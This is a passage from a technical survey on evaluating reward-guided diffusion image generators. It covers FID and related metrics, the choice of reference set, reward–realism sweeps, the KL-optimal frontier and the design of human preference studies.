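where $x'$ and $y'$ come from different images than $x$ and $y$. The quantity is zero when generated images are as similar to real ones as each kind is to itself. Averages over pairs of distinct images estimate each term without bias, so KID is right on average even with 100 images. It is still noisy at that size, and an individual estimate can come out negative. The cubic kernel also registers differences in skewness, which FID ignores. KID is therefore the better choice for small samples, though like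 FID it merges artefacts and lost variety into one number.

Precision and recall separate artefacts, which should lower precision, from a collapse onto a few patterns, which should lower recall. Lee and Lee's version draws a ball around each real image in feature space, out to its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the ball of the nearest real image. Recall reverses the roles and is the share of real images that fall inside the ball of the nearest generated image. The balls shrink as the sets grow, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size here too.

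Both measures have known faults. An isolated real image gets a very large ball, and some versions of precision then count poor generated images inside it as realistic. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) illustrates this with a synthetic example where precision is a perfect but misleading 1. Density and coverage are later metrics designed to fix the problem. Density counts how many real images' balls contain each generated image, so a generated image that falls only in one outlier's ball adds little to the score. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their ball.

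Newer work suggests that these repairs are incomplete. *Position* (2025) tested existing metrics of fidelity and diversity on simple checks with pass criteria fixed in advance, and every metric failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions, but acknowledges that nobody knows how a correct metric should behave on real data, so plots of real models can't show which pair of metrics is best. *CADMA* (2026) argues that the usual recall-style metrics systematically overestimate coverage, and that two generators with similar recall can have different faults, one missing whole categories and the other repeating itself within categories. If so, high recall is weak evidence that guidance has preserved variety.

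Another option is to keep the FID formula but replace Inception-v3, often with DINOv2. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises two earlier findings that motivate the replacement. FID underrates diffusion models of faces relative to human judgement, and it is sensitive to how well generated images match ImageNet's classes, which is misleading for faces. Distances computed with DINOv2 features are on a different scale from those computed with Inception features, and so are their errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests at 50,000 images, the average error was 6.9 with DINOv2 and 0.63 with Inception.

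*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that even distances based on DINO or CLIP have limitations, because networks built for recognition learn to disregard texture and sharpness, and averaging features over the whole image hides local artefacts. Added texture noise is a main form of off-manifold exploitation in guided diffusion, so a remedy that removes it might score little better on any of these metrics.

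FID can also fall without the images becoming more realistic. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) points out that the best generators now have lower FIDs than real validation images, when both are compared with the training set. It averages normalised distances over six networks, and presents the result as more robust than FID but no replacement for human evaluation. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" in connection with training a generator to reduce Fréchet distances on fixed networks, which can leave mismatches those networks do not detect. Choosing a remedy's settings by FID is a milder form of the same problem, so FID, like a held-out scorer, should not be used for tuning.

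### The reference set

Successful guidance narrows a sampler's output, which can worsen its FID against a broad reference set. If the user wants one species of bird, a good sampler should produce only that species, not a random selection from ImageNet. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all of ImageNet, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 among images of the wanted species. A sampler that reproduces the species perfectly gets an FID of $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ against ImageNet, which is worse than the 0 of a sampler that ignores the guidance. Against images of the species, the two scores are swapped and the ranking is correct.

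The same conflict appears when no reward model guides generation. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the ImageReward score. FID improved too on two collections of faces, but got worse on COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), Flickr30K and ImageNet. KID and a DINOv2 version of FID depended on the dataset in a similar way.

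Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how spread out the reference set is. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces, precision alone accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall alone for almost none. On ImageNet, recall alone accounted for 95% and precision alone for 69%, so FID mostly tracked variety when the reference set was broad. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because the evidence comes from one generator and six datasets, and the prompts changed along with the datasets.

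Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examine the COCO result by splitting FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total. At 50 steps the FID was 14.6, and one direction contributed 24% of it. When they matched that direction to descriptions of photographs, it mostly ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images sat towards the simple end. About two thirds of the rise in FID with more steps came from a further shift along this direction, not from new artefacts.

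They also report that strengthening classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, raises ImageReward on COCO prompts while FID steadily worsens. Preference models tend to favour strongly guided images, so the higher ImageReward doesn't show that FID is wrong. A shift towards single subjects affects FID whether it is harmless, because the user wanted a portrait, or a fault, because the user wanted a crowded market.

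For guidance towards a class, real images of that class are a natural reference. The choice is less clear for an aesthetic score or a preference model, because no collection of real images shows the correct result. One option is to approximate the reward-tilted distribution by generating a large unguided set, weighting each image by $e^{\lambda r}$, and using the weighted mean and covariance as the reference. This works only while $\lambda$ is small enough that many images keep a meaningful weight, and it measures faithfulness to the model, not to real photographs.

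### The bird benchmark

Lee and Lee built their bird benchmark to distinguish successful narrowing from damage. Its 143 species each belong to one of 30 ImageNet bird classes, with 2 to 20 species per class, and come from a dataset of about 90,000 photographs covering 525 species. Classifier-free guidance steers the diffusion model to the parent class, such as hummingbird, while the steering classifier pushes each sample towards its species. A separate classifier judges the samples, and Lee and Lee call the accuracy on it "validity". Each condition has 9,152 images, 64 per species, and they varied the guidance strength for each model.

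The evaluation uses two FIDs, one with ImageNet as the reference and the other, called Child FID, with the bird dataset. If the first rises while the second falls, this is interpreted as successful narrowing, and if both rise, as damage. The table gives results for three models: DiT, which predicts the noise, SiT, which predicts a mixture of noise and image called the velocity, and JiT-H, which predicts the clean image. The strengths are not comparable across models.

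| Model | Guidance strength | Validity | FID against ImageNet | Child FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0 | 14.1% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| SiT | 0 | 13.7% | 5.1 | 41.6 |
| JiT-H | 0 | 14.0% | 5.5 | 41.0 |
| DiT | 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| SiT | 1 | 26.6% | 8.2 | 34.7 |
| JiT-H | 3 | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| DiT | 0.5 | 29.6% | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| JiT-H | 8 | 26.0% | 12.2 | 30.6 |

At a validity of about 26.6%, DiT and JiT-H score about the same on the ImageNet reference (6.7 and 6.9), but their child FIDs are 38.1 and 32.9. About 1.8 points of this gap existed without species guidance, so guidance accounts for perhaps 3.4 points. Although each condition has only one random seed, the gap is probably real, because both models have the same number of images and the differences in bias between Chen and colleagues' generators were far smaller than 3 points.

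The FIDs against ImageNet are harder to interpret. Values near 5 are surprisingly low for a set of only birds compared with a reference covering 1,000 classes of all kinds, so the reference actually used may have been narrower than described.

PixelFlow, a fourth model, which predicts velocity and works directly on pixels, shows the clearest sign of damage. Its Child FID improves from 44.1 without species guidance to 36.2 at strength 2, then worsens to 47.7 at strength 5. Validity peaks at 20.5% at strength 0.5 and drops to 18.1% at strength 5, so the extra guidance damaged the images without making them more recognisable. JiT-H's Child FID also rises again, but only slightly, from 30.6 at strength 8 to 31.4 at strength 10.

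Child FID has its own limits. Lee and Lee pool all the generated species and compare them with the whole bird dataset, because 64 images per species would be far too few for a separate FID. The dataset includes hundreds of species that no sample aimed for, so even a perfect sampler would score above zero. Pooling also means that the score would not change if the model generated perfect swans when asked for penguins and perfect penguins when asked for swans, so Child FID has to be read together with validity. Guidance could also lower Child FID partly by producing closer views, because the dataset's curators cropped the photographs so that the bird fills at least half of each one.

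More seriously, DiT's collapse cannot be detected from its own Child FID scores, only by comparing it with other models or measuring variety. As strength increases from 0.1 to 0.5, DiT's samples become visibly repetitive, yet its Child FID improves from 38.1 to 36.7. Under Lee and Lee's own rule, this fall combined with the rise in ImageNet FID would count as success.

For that reason they also report precision and recall on DINOv2 features. DiT has the highest precision of any model, 0.24, but its recall never exceeds about 0.49. JiT-H has lower precision, 0.17 to 0.19, and recall of up to 0.59. Lee and Lee interpret high precision with low recall as a sign of mode collapse, in which a model produces a narrow set of realistic images. This matches the generated images, but recall responds only weakly to guidance. At DiT's strongest setting it is still about 0.45, a small drop given the obvious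 loss of variety. Recall also depends strongly on model size. The smallest JiT model reaches only 0.37, below DiT, even though its best Child FID (31.3) is much better than DiT's (36.7).

Lee and Lee conclude that what the network predicts determines how well it tolerates guidance, but the models also differ in other ways. DiT and SiT work in a compressed image space and have 675 million parameters in the diffusion model, while JiT-H works on pixels and has 953 million. DiT and SiT are the closest match because they share an architecture and training data, and SiT's Child FID is 3.4 points better at equal validity. The small JiT model has only 131 million parameters, so size alone can't explain JiT's advantage in Child FID.

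Their only fully controlled test is a toy problem with data on two crossing lines, embedded in up to 512 dimensions. With identical networks, 93% of guided samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, 22% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise. The ranking was the same with two other guidance methods on the birds and with 34 species of butterfly. These results are fairly good evidence for their conclusion, though no experiment at the scale of real images has changed only the prediction target. Comparisons of remedies can avoid most of these confounds, because the evaluator can run the same diffusion model with and without the remedy and compare Child FID at equal validity.

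## Tracing the reward–realism curve and pricing a remedy

Comparing Child FID at equal validity is close to a matched-reward comparison, which compares the realism of two methods' images when both methods reach the same reward. Most papers report each method at one guidance strength, and the rewards at those settings rarely match. A fair comparison therefore needs a reward–realism curve for each method, which plots the target reward against a realism measure such as FID as guidance strength varies.

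### Running the sweep

1. Fix the prompts, the starting noise, the number of sampling steps and the number of images, and use the same ones in every run.
2. Run the plain method at strength 0 and at five or more increasing strengths, until the reward stops rising or the images fall apart.
3. Do the same with the remedy switched on, over its own range of strengths.
4. Score the finished images from every run, plot the results, and join neighbouring points.
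5. Choose a reward that both curves reach and compare the realism there. If the nearest points are far apart, run another strength between them.

A remedy that alters only the guidance term has no effect at strength 0, so the curves with and without it should start from the same point. If they don't, the remedy changes the sampler in some other way, and part of its effect is unrelated to the reward.

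Very strong guidance can lower the reward, as Chang, Kim and Ye (2025) report in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* for the methods they compared with their own. The curve then bends back, so two strengths give the same reward, and the evaluator should use the one with better realism.

The curves also give a remedy's exchange rate between two stated operating points, which is the realism gained divided by the target reward given up. Between neighbouring points on a single curve, the same ratio shows how much realism is lost for a little more reward. A remedy should beat the rate that the plain method gets when its guidance is turned down enough to produce the same drop in reward.

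If the two curves cover different ranges of reward, the evaluator should not compare them. Extending a curve past its last point assumes that the realism lost per unit of reward stays constant, but this loss usually rises steeply towards the end. If only one method reaches a certain reward, that is still worth reporting, but it does not show which method is better.

### A worked sweep

Liao and colleagues published a sweep for two shell methods, DSG and their own DiffRGD. Both generate faces to fit a segmentation map, which labels regions such as hair, skin and eyes. The reward axis is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between the requested regions and those that a segmentation network finds in the generated face, with 1 being a perfect match. The same network, BiSeNet, appears to supply the steering loss, so mIoU can serve as the target reward here but cannot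 detect exploitation. Each setting has 100 images. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Strength | mIoU | FID | FID added per extra 0.01 of mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.05 | 0.53 | 95.69 | – |
| DSG | 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.00 | 0.6 |
| DSG | 0.2 | 0.90 | 157.82 | 3.4 |
| DSG | 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.77 | 30.3 |
| DiffRGD | 10 | 0.74 | 80.73 | – |
| DiffRGD | 30 | 0.82 | 89.03 | 1.0 |
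| DiffRGD | 50 | 0.84 | 93.47 | 2.2 |
| DiffRGD | 100 | 0.86 | 108.33 | 7.4 |

On both curves, each 0.01 gain in mIoU adds more to FID as reward rises. For DSG, the increase grows from 0.6 FID points at the weak end to about 30 at the strong end. For DiffRGD, it grows from 1.0 to 7.4 over a much shorter range. The later figures are rough because mIoU is given to only two decimals. A step from 0.84 to 0.86 could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03, which puts DiffRGD's last figure between 5 and 15.

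DiffRGD has a data point at an mIoU of 0.82 but DSG does not, so comparing them there requires interpolating between DSG's points at 0.76 and 0.90. Since 0.82 is 43% of the way between them, linear interpolation gives DSG an FID of about 130, compared with 89 for DiffRGD.

The straight line is a fair estimate for DSG, though it may slightly overstate the FID. A user could run strength 0.2 on 43% of the images and strength 0.1 on the rest, for an average mIoU of about 0.82. Apart from small-sample error, the FID of such a mixture is never higher than the same weighted average of the two FIDs, so DSG can reach an FID of 130. A single intermediate strength might do better. If DSG's FID rises more steeply as mIoU increases, its FID at 0.82 can't be below 114, the value that comes from extending the flatter segment before 0.76. DiffRGD's advantage at this mIoU is then between 25 and 41 points.

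FID values computed from 100 images are badly inflated, but the gaps between methods seem more stable. Two of the settings, DSG at 0.1 and DiffRGD at 30, also appear in the paper's main comparison, which uses 150 images and averages over resampled sets. Their FIDs there are 117.48 and 96.10, each about 7 points higher than in the sweep, perhaps because resampled sets contain repeated images. The gap between the two methods is 21.4 points, compared with 21.0 in the sweep, so an advantage of 25 points or more is probably real. The 4.4-point difference between DiffRGD's strengths of 30 and 50 is much less certain.

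The two curves overlap only between mIoU 0.74 and 0.86. DiffRGD has no point above 0.86, so the sweep can't show which method is better at 0.90. Extending DiffRGD's last segment to 0.90 gives an FID of about 138, which is better than DSG's 158. But DiffRGD's FID increase per unit of mIoU more than doubled from each segment to the next, so its true FID at 0.90 would probably be higher, and the curves might cross. DiffRGD may not be able to reach 0.90, since doubling the strength from 50 to 100 raised mIoU by only 0.02.

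The exchange rate depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a paper had reported only DSG at strength 0.3 and DiffRGD at strength 50. Switching to DiffRGD would improve FID by 155 points and lower mIoU by 0.09, a rate of 17 points per 0.01. But by the straight-line estimate, lowering DSG's strength until it lost the same 0.09 of mIoU would improve FID by at least 111 points, so at least 72% of the apparent improvement could be had without DiffRGD. Starting from DSG at strength 0.2, DiffRGD's rate is 10.7 points per 0.01, and lowering DSG's strength would supply about a third of the gain.

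The sweep compares two shell methods, DiffRGD and DSG. It leaves out unconstrained guidance, which the paper reports at only one strength for this task, so it does not show whether a shell constraint beats unconstrained guidance at a lower strength. DiffRGD also takes 16.2 seconds per image on this task, while DSG takes 4.4, so a DSG user could generate three or four images in the time DiffRGD takes to generate one, and keep the best.

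### The best possible curve

Even a perfect sampler has to give up some realism to gain reward. The minimum loss depends on how realism is measured, and it is known exactly for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a guided distribution $q$ from the original distribution $p$ is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over guided samples, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if guidance changed nothing, and grows as the guided samples become ones that the original model would rarely produce.

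For a given KL divergence, the distribution with the highest average reward is a reward-tilted distribution, $\tilde p(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, for some weight $\lambda$. The reason is an identity that holds for every distribution $q$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $q$, and the KL term after it is never negative. The left side is therefore largest when $q$ equals $\tilde p$, so no other distribution with the same KL from $p$ can have a higher average reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi give the same result as a trade-off in which the tilted distribution maximises the reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe reward-based fine-tuning using a version of this objective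 that sums the KL over sampling steps.

Raising $\lambda$ from zero traces out the ideal frontier, the best reward–KL curve that any method could achieve. A small increase in $\lambda$ raises the average reward at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under $\tilde p$, and it raises the KL at $\lambda$ times that rate. At any point on the frontier, KL therefore grows at a rate of $\lambda$ nats per unit of added reward. This rate rises all the way along the curve, even for a perfect sampler. DSG and DiffRGD also lose more realism per unit of added reward as the reward increases, but this is not, on its own, evidence that either method exploits the reward.

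A method can have a high KL because it is further along the frontier, where higher reward requires more KL, or because it sits above the frontier, with more KL than its reward requires. Turning the guidance down moves the method along its own curve, whereas a useful remedy brings it closer to the frontier.

### A Gaussian example

Dandapanthula and Boffi solve a case in which both parts can be calculated. Take samples from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and let the reward be $r(x) = -(x-1)^2$, which is highest one unit from the mean. Any Gaussian result with mean $m$ and variance $v$ then has

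$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -(1-m)^2 - v, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(m^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\big)$$

Without guidance, the average reward is −2 and the KL is 0. Exact tilting gives a mean of $m = 2\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$ and a variance of $v = 1/(1+2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the mean is 2/3 and the variance is 1/3, so the average reward is −0.444 and the KL is 0.438.

One-particle guidance approximates this by following the reward gradient of a single possible finished sample, as the Meta Flow Maps sampler would with $N = 1$. In this example, the average of that gradient equals the gradient computed at the clean estimate, so the result also applies to ordinary guidance. With very small steps, Dandapanthula and Boffi find

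$$m = \sqrt{\pi\lambda}\;e^{-\lambda}\,\mathrm{erfi}\big(\sqrt{\lambda}\big), \qquad v = e^{-2\lambda}$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(z) = \tfrac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{u^2}du$. At $\lambda = 1$, the mean is 1.076, slightly past the reward maximum, and the variance is 0.135. The reward is −0.141 and the KL is 1.147.

At $\lambda = 1$, one-particle guidance got a higher reward than exact tilting (−0.141 against −0.444), but its KL was also 0.71 nats higher. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a higher reward requires more KL even on the frontier. Exact tilting reaches the same reward of −0.141 at $\lambda \approx 3.49$, with a KL of 0.983. About 0.55 of the extra nats, or roughly three quarters, were therefore needed for the higher reward, which the user did not ask for. The other 0.16 put the method above the frontier.

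The distance above the frontier depends strongly on the strength. The table repeats the calculation for three values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ for one-particle guidance | Reward | KL | Lowest possible KL for that reward | Excess KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.444 | 0.447 | 0.439 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.141 | 1.147 | 0.983 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.097 | 2.328 | 1.170 | 1.16 |

Halving the strength to 0.5 gives almost exactly the reward that exact tilting reaches at $\lambda = 1$, with only 0.01 nats of excess KL. At that reward, any remedy would improve only negligibly on turning the guidance down, even Dandapanthula and Boffi's reward damping, which reproduces exact tilting in this setting. At $\lambda = 2$, however, the method's KL is about twice what is necessary, so a remedy could improve on it substantially. This is a reason to compare remedies at several rewards.

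The example has only one dimension, so it probably understates what a remedy could gain for images. In the formulas, the effect of guidance depends on $\lambda$ times the variance of the data in each direction. When that product is 0.5, guidance matches exact tilting at about twice the intended strength, and when it is 1, at about 3.5 times. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a single guidance strength will push the high-variance directions too far relative to the low-variance ones. Lowering the strength reduces this mismatch but does not remove it.

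### Looking for the frontier in image models

The unguided images weighted by $e^{\lambda r}$, suggested earlier as an FID reference, can also be used to estimate the start of the frontier for a real image model. If image $i$ has weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, the weighted average of the scores estimates the reward at that $\lambda$, and $\sum_i w_i \ln(n w_i)$ estimates the KL, where $n$ is the number of images. The KL estimate can't exceed $\ln n$, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 images, and it becomes unreliable well before that. Strong guidance might reach a much larger KL.

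Ordinary guidance also lets us directly bound how far the images depart from the unguided model. Each guided step adds a shift $s\,g_t$ to the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, where $g_t$ is the reward gradient. The KL of this step from the unguided step is $s^2\|g_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$. Summing over the steps and averaging over the guided runs gives only an upper bound on the KL of the finished images, because many paths can lead to the same image. The calculation needs no reference images, but it fails for methods like DSG that fix the length of every step. These steps lie on a surface that has probability zero under a Gaussian, so their KL is infinite however good the images look.

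The frontier is different when FID measures realism. In the one-dimensional example, suppose FID uses $x$ as its only feature and the unguided distribution as the reference. At a reward of −0.141, the tilted distribution has an FID of 1.18. A sampler that moves every unguided sample 73% of the way towards the reward maximum reaches the same reward with an FID of 1.08. (One-particle guidance has an FID of 1.56.) Exact sampling is therefore not quite optimal on an FID plot, and a method that beats it there may be no closer to the correct distribution.

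### Studies that match the reward

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compare methods for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reinforcement learning. Here the amount of training plays the role of guidance strength in a sweep, and stopping early is an alternative to a remedy that requires no new method. Their method, SGPO, divides the denoising process into three stages with a different training reward in each, and uses the preference reward only in the middle stage. To make the comparison fair, they trained every method until its score from an aesthetic predictor rose from the original model's 5.51 to nearly 6.0, then compared the methods on the other measures.

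| Method | Aesthetic score (trained on) | FID | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | – | 0.916 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 95.15 | 0.897 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 63.31 | 0.793 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 72.37 | 0.829 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 53.32 | 0.965 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 74.25 | 0.723 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 101.4 | 0.676 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.36 | 0.998 |

The clearest comparison is between DDPO and SGPO, because the SGPO in the table is DDPO with the staged rewards added. Their aesthetic scores are nearly the same, but SGPO has about half the FID and a higher ImageReward. Five of the seven fine-tuned models have a lower ImageReward than the original model. Their aesthetic scores, which were the training reward, all rose by about the same amount, so that score alone barely distinguishes the methods.

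The rewards match only approximately, and the difference affects the FID comparison. SGPO's aesthetic score rose by 0.453 and B2Diff's by 0.515, a 14% larger gain. If FID rose in proportion to the gain, SGPO would have an FID of about 56 at B2Diff's score, slightly worse than B2Diff's 53. This assumption is crude, because small samples give even an unchanged model a positive FID. If that starting value were above about 20, SGPO would keep its lead. The table leaves the original model's FID blank, which suggests that its images served as the reference set. Because the starting value is unknown, SGPO's lead over B2Diff on FID is uncertain. Its lead over DDPO is clear, since DDPO gained only 8% more reward than SGPO and has nearly double the FID.

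Yan and colleagues also track the other metrics over a range of aesthetic scores, which is closer to a full curve. They report that SGPO resists reward hacking fairly well below a score of 7 and gets slightly worse late in training, but stays ahead of the other methods throughout. This evidence comes from fine-tuning, so it does not show that staged rewards would help a guided sampler. The same experiment would be easy to adapt to guidance, though, by searching for the right guidance strength instead of deciding when to stop training.

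Chang and colleagues vary the guidance scale in image editing, where the goal is to raise an existing image's reward. Their method starts from the sampling path that leads to the source image and repeatedly adjusts the whole path, using the reward gradient at the finished image and a penalty on the size of the adjustments. The competing methods convert the source image back into noise and then sample again with guidance. For 100 images, Chang and colleagues plot ImageReward, the target reward, against LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the edited image and its source, over a range of guidance scales. They report that their method has a dominant Pareto front, meaning that no competing point beats its points on both axes.

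They also compared the methods at equal compute. Even when the competing methods were given enough extra optimisation steps to match the number of arithmetic operations, they had lower rewards and changed the source image more. Extra iterations made the authors' own method more faithful to the source. The better curve is therefore unlikely to be due only to more computation.

Gradient ascent, one of the paper's baselines, shows the limits of the vertical axis. It ignores the diffusion model and adds the reward gradient directly to the pixels. In the main comparison on 300 images, it reaches an ImageReward of 1.909 at an LPIPS of 0.147, while the paper's own method reaches 1.891 at 0.172. Gradient ascent is better on both axes of the plot, so the claim of a dominant front presumably refers only to the guided samplers. The held-out scores favor the paper's method, which raised HPSv2 from 0.239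 to 0.253 and the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 6.11, while gradient ascent lowered them to 0.225 and 5.58. LPIPS measures closeness to the source image, and an adversarial change to the pixels can raise the reward a lot while staying close to the source.

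## Collecting and reading human ratings

Held-out scorers revealed the problem with gradient ascent in Chang and colleagues' comparison, but asking people is a more direct check. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues had people rate images from four models for 1,000 captions. CogView2 ranked first by FID, but the raters put it third for realism.

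Ratings can also expose reward exploitation. *GLIDE* (2021) compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which steers sampling with the gradient of a CLIP model's score for how well the image matches the caption. CLIP guidance seemed able to raise the CLIP score much further, but the paper suggested that it might be finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model. *GLIDE* then had raters compare images in pairs and computed Elo scores from their choices. The table gives the win rates that those scores imply.

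| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance against no guidance | 73% | 78% |
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |

CLIP guidance made images fit their captions better, so the rise in CLIP score was not all exploitation. But CLIP guidance barely improved realism, and raters preferred classifier-free guidance for both caption fit and realism, which contradicts the CLIP score.

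### Which pairs to show

Each pair should contain one image made with the remedy and one made with the plain method, using the same prompt and starting noise. The evaluator sets the plain method's guidance strength so that the two sets of images have the same average target reward. Rewards will still differ within individual pairs, but the evaluator should keep every pair, because dropping the unequal ones would mean selecting images by their outcome.

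Researchers have to fix the rule for choosing images before anyone looks at them. *Improving Sample Quality of Diffusion Models Using Self-Attention Guidance* (2022) generated 500 image pairs with shared seeds and did not cherry-pick or filter them.

In a human comparison, the choice of guidance strengths matters as much as the choice of images. *GLIDE* ran a separate sweep with human raters for each type of guidance, then compared the best settings. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) instead tuned its settings against an automated proxy for photorealism ratings. This requires fewer human ratings, but any flaw in the proxy affects which images the raters see. Neither procedure compares methods at equal target reward, so a method could win because it sits at a different point on the reward–realism curve.

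Raters who see only one image per prompt can't tell whether a method keeps producing similar images for that prompt. The self-attention study showed raters groups of four images, and similarly showing four images per prompt from each method would probably reveal collapses like the one in DiT's birds. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* used a separate question to measure diversity.

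### What to ask

Realism and prompt match need separate questions because a remedy can improve one and damage the other. On the survey form in *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025), raters choose which image looks more realistic, then which better fits the prompt, and can answer "They are equal" both times. The realism question should catch artefacts, and the prompt question should catch missing subjects, such as a fly that the prompt asked for. Raters might not mark down an unrequested pedestrian on either question, so unrequested content may need its own question.

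In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025), 60 raters gave one overall preference covering both aesthetics and prompt adherence, although prompts that tested lettering or counting had their own questions. *Alchemist* (2025) uses four criteria, including one for defects and distortions, and tests each separately for significance. If the four tests were independent, a method with no real effect would have a 19% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level, so a study should name its main question in advance.

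Wording also affects how well raters agree. Otani and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. With generic labels on a five-point scale, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for caption match. More specific questions, such as whether the image looked AI-generated or real, raised alpha to 0.39 and 0.26.

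### Ties, order and raters

Raters need a way to say that they see no difference. *GLIDE* counts a tie as half a win for each method, while other studies drop ties, which makes the same answers look more decisive. If 40% of raters choose the remedy, 30% choose the baseline and 30% see no difference, the remedy's win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win and 57% if they are dropped. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either figure.

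For each rater, the order of the pairs and the left-right position within each pair should be random, so that fatigue or a habit of clicking left doesn't favour one method.

Several raters should see each pair so that their agreement can be measured. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, of which 20 used human ratings. Four of those 20 gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported agreement. Results also depend on who the raters are. On a crowdsourcing site, workers selected only by age, experience and approval rate had an agreement (alpha) of 0.11 on realism and gave Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5. Workers with the site's "Master" qualification had an alpha of 0.53 and gave the same images 2.65. Careless answers tend to pull a paired comparison towards 50%, which could hide a real advantage.

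Experts may also notice different things from other people. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) recruited 22 general users and 15 researchers and students who knew common diffusion artefacts such as oversaturation. A strongly guided image might please general users and annoy experts, so it makes sense to report the groups separately.

Agreement can be low even when the raters are good. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters compared grids of images, and their agreement, measured by kappa (a similar statistic), ranged from 0.33 to 0.58 depending on the prompts. When raters did not agree at all on a prompt, both models had usually produced relevant images.

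### How many pairs

If each of $n$ pairs gets one answer and a fraction $\hat p$ prefers the remedy, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

With 200 pairs and a 55% preference, this gives 48% to 62%, which includes no preference at all. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a true preference $p$ from 50%, with an 80% chance of success, is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

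| True preference for the remedy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

A study with 200 pairs is large enough to detect a 60% preference, but it would detect a 55% preference only about 29% of the time. Whenever it did, it would overestimate the preference, because the observed preference has to reach about 57% to be significant.

These figures treat every answer as independent, but answers about the same pair are correlated, so extra raters on a pair provide less information than extra pairs. With $m$ raters on each of $n$ pairs and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same pair, the $nm$ answers are equivalent to about $nm/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.2, 5,000 answers would be equivalent to about 860 independent ones with 25 raters on each of 200 pairs, and to about 2,800 with five raters on each of 1,000 pairs.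 Three to five raters per pair is therefore a reasonable compromise.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), a fine-tuning paper, used 18 raters and 60 prompts, and counted a prompt as a win if most raters preferred the paper's model. With 60 prompts, a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 72%, regardless of the number of raters. Otani and colleagues say in one passage that ranking four models reliably takes more than 100 prompts, and in another that it takes more than 500. Two strengths of the same sampler probably differ less than those models do, so either figure may be too low for comparing remedies.

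### A survey of robust classifier guidance

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, ran one of the few human studies of a remedy for reward exploitation in gradient guidance. They sampled 200 ImageNet classes at random and generated two images for each class, using the same class-conditional diffusion model and random seed. They guided one image with an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images and the other with a classifier also trained to resist adversarial changes.

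Raters saw the two images in random order with the class name and the question "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" They could answer left, right or same. Each pair received 19 to 36 answers, 5,018 in total. Of these, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one, leaving 27.2% for "same".

Kawar and colleagues also counted pairs, treating an image as preferred if more than a set percentage of the raters who picked a side chose it. They varied that percentage from 50% to 80%.

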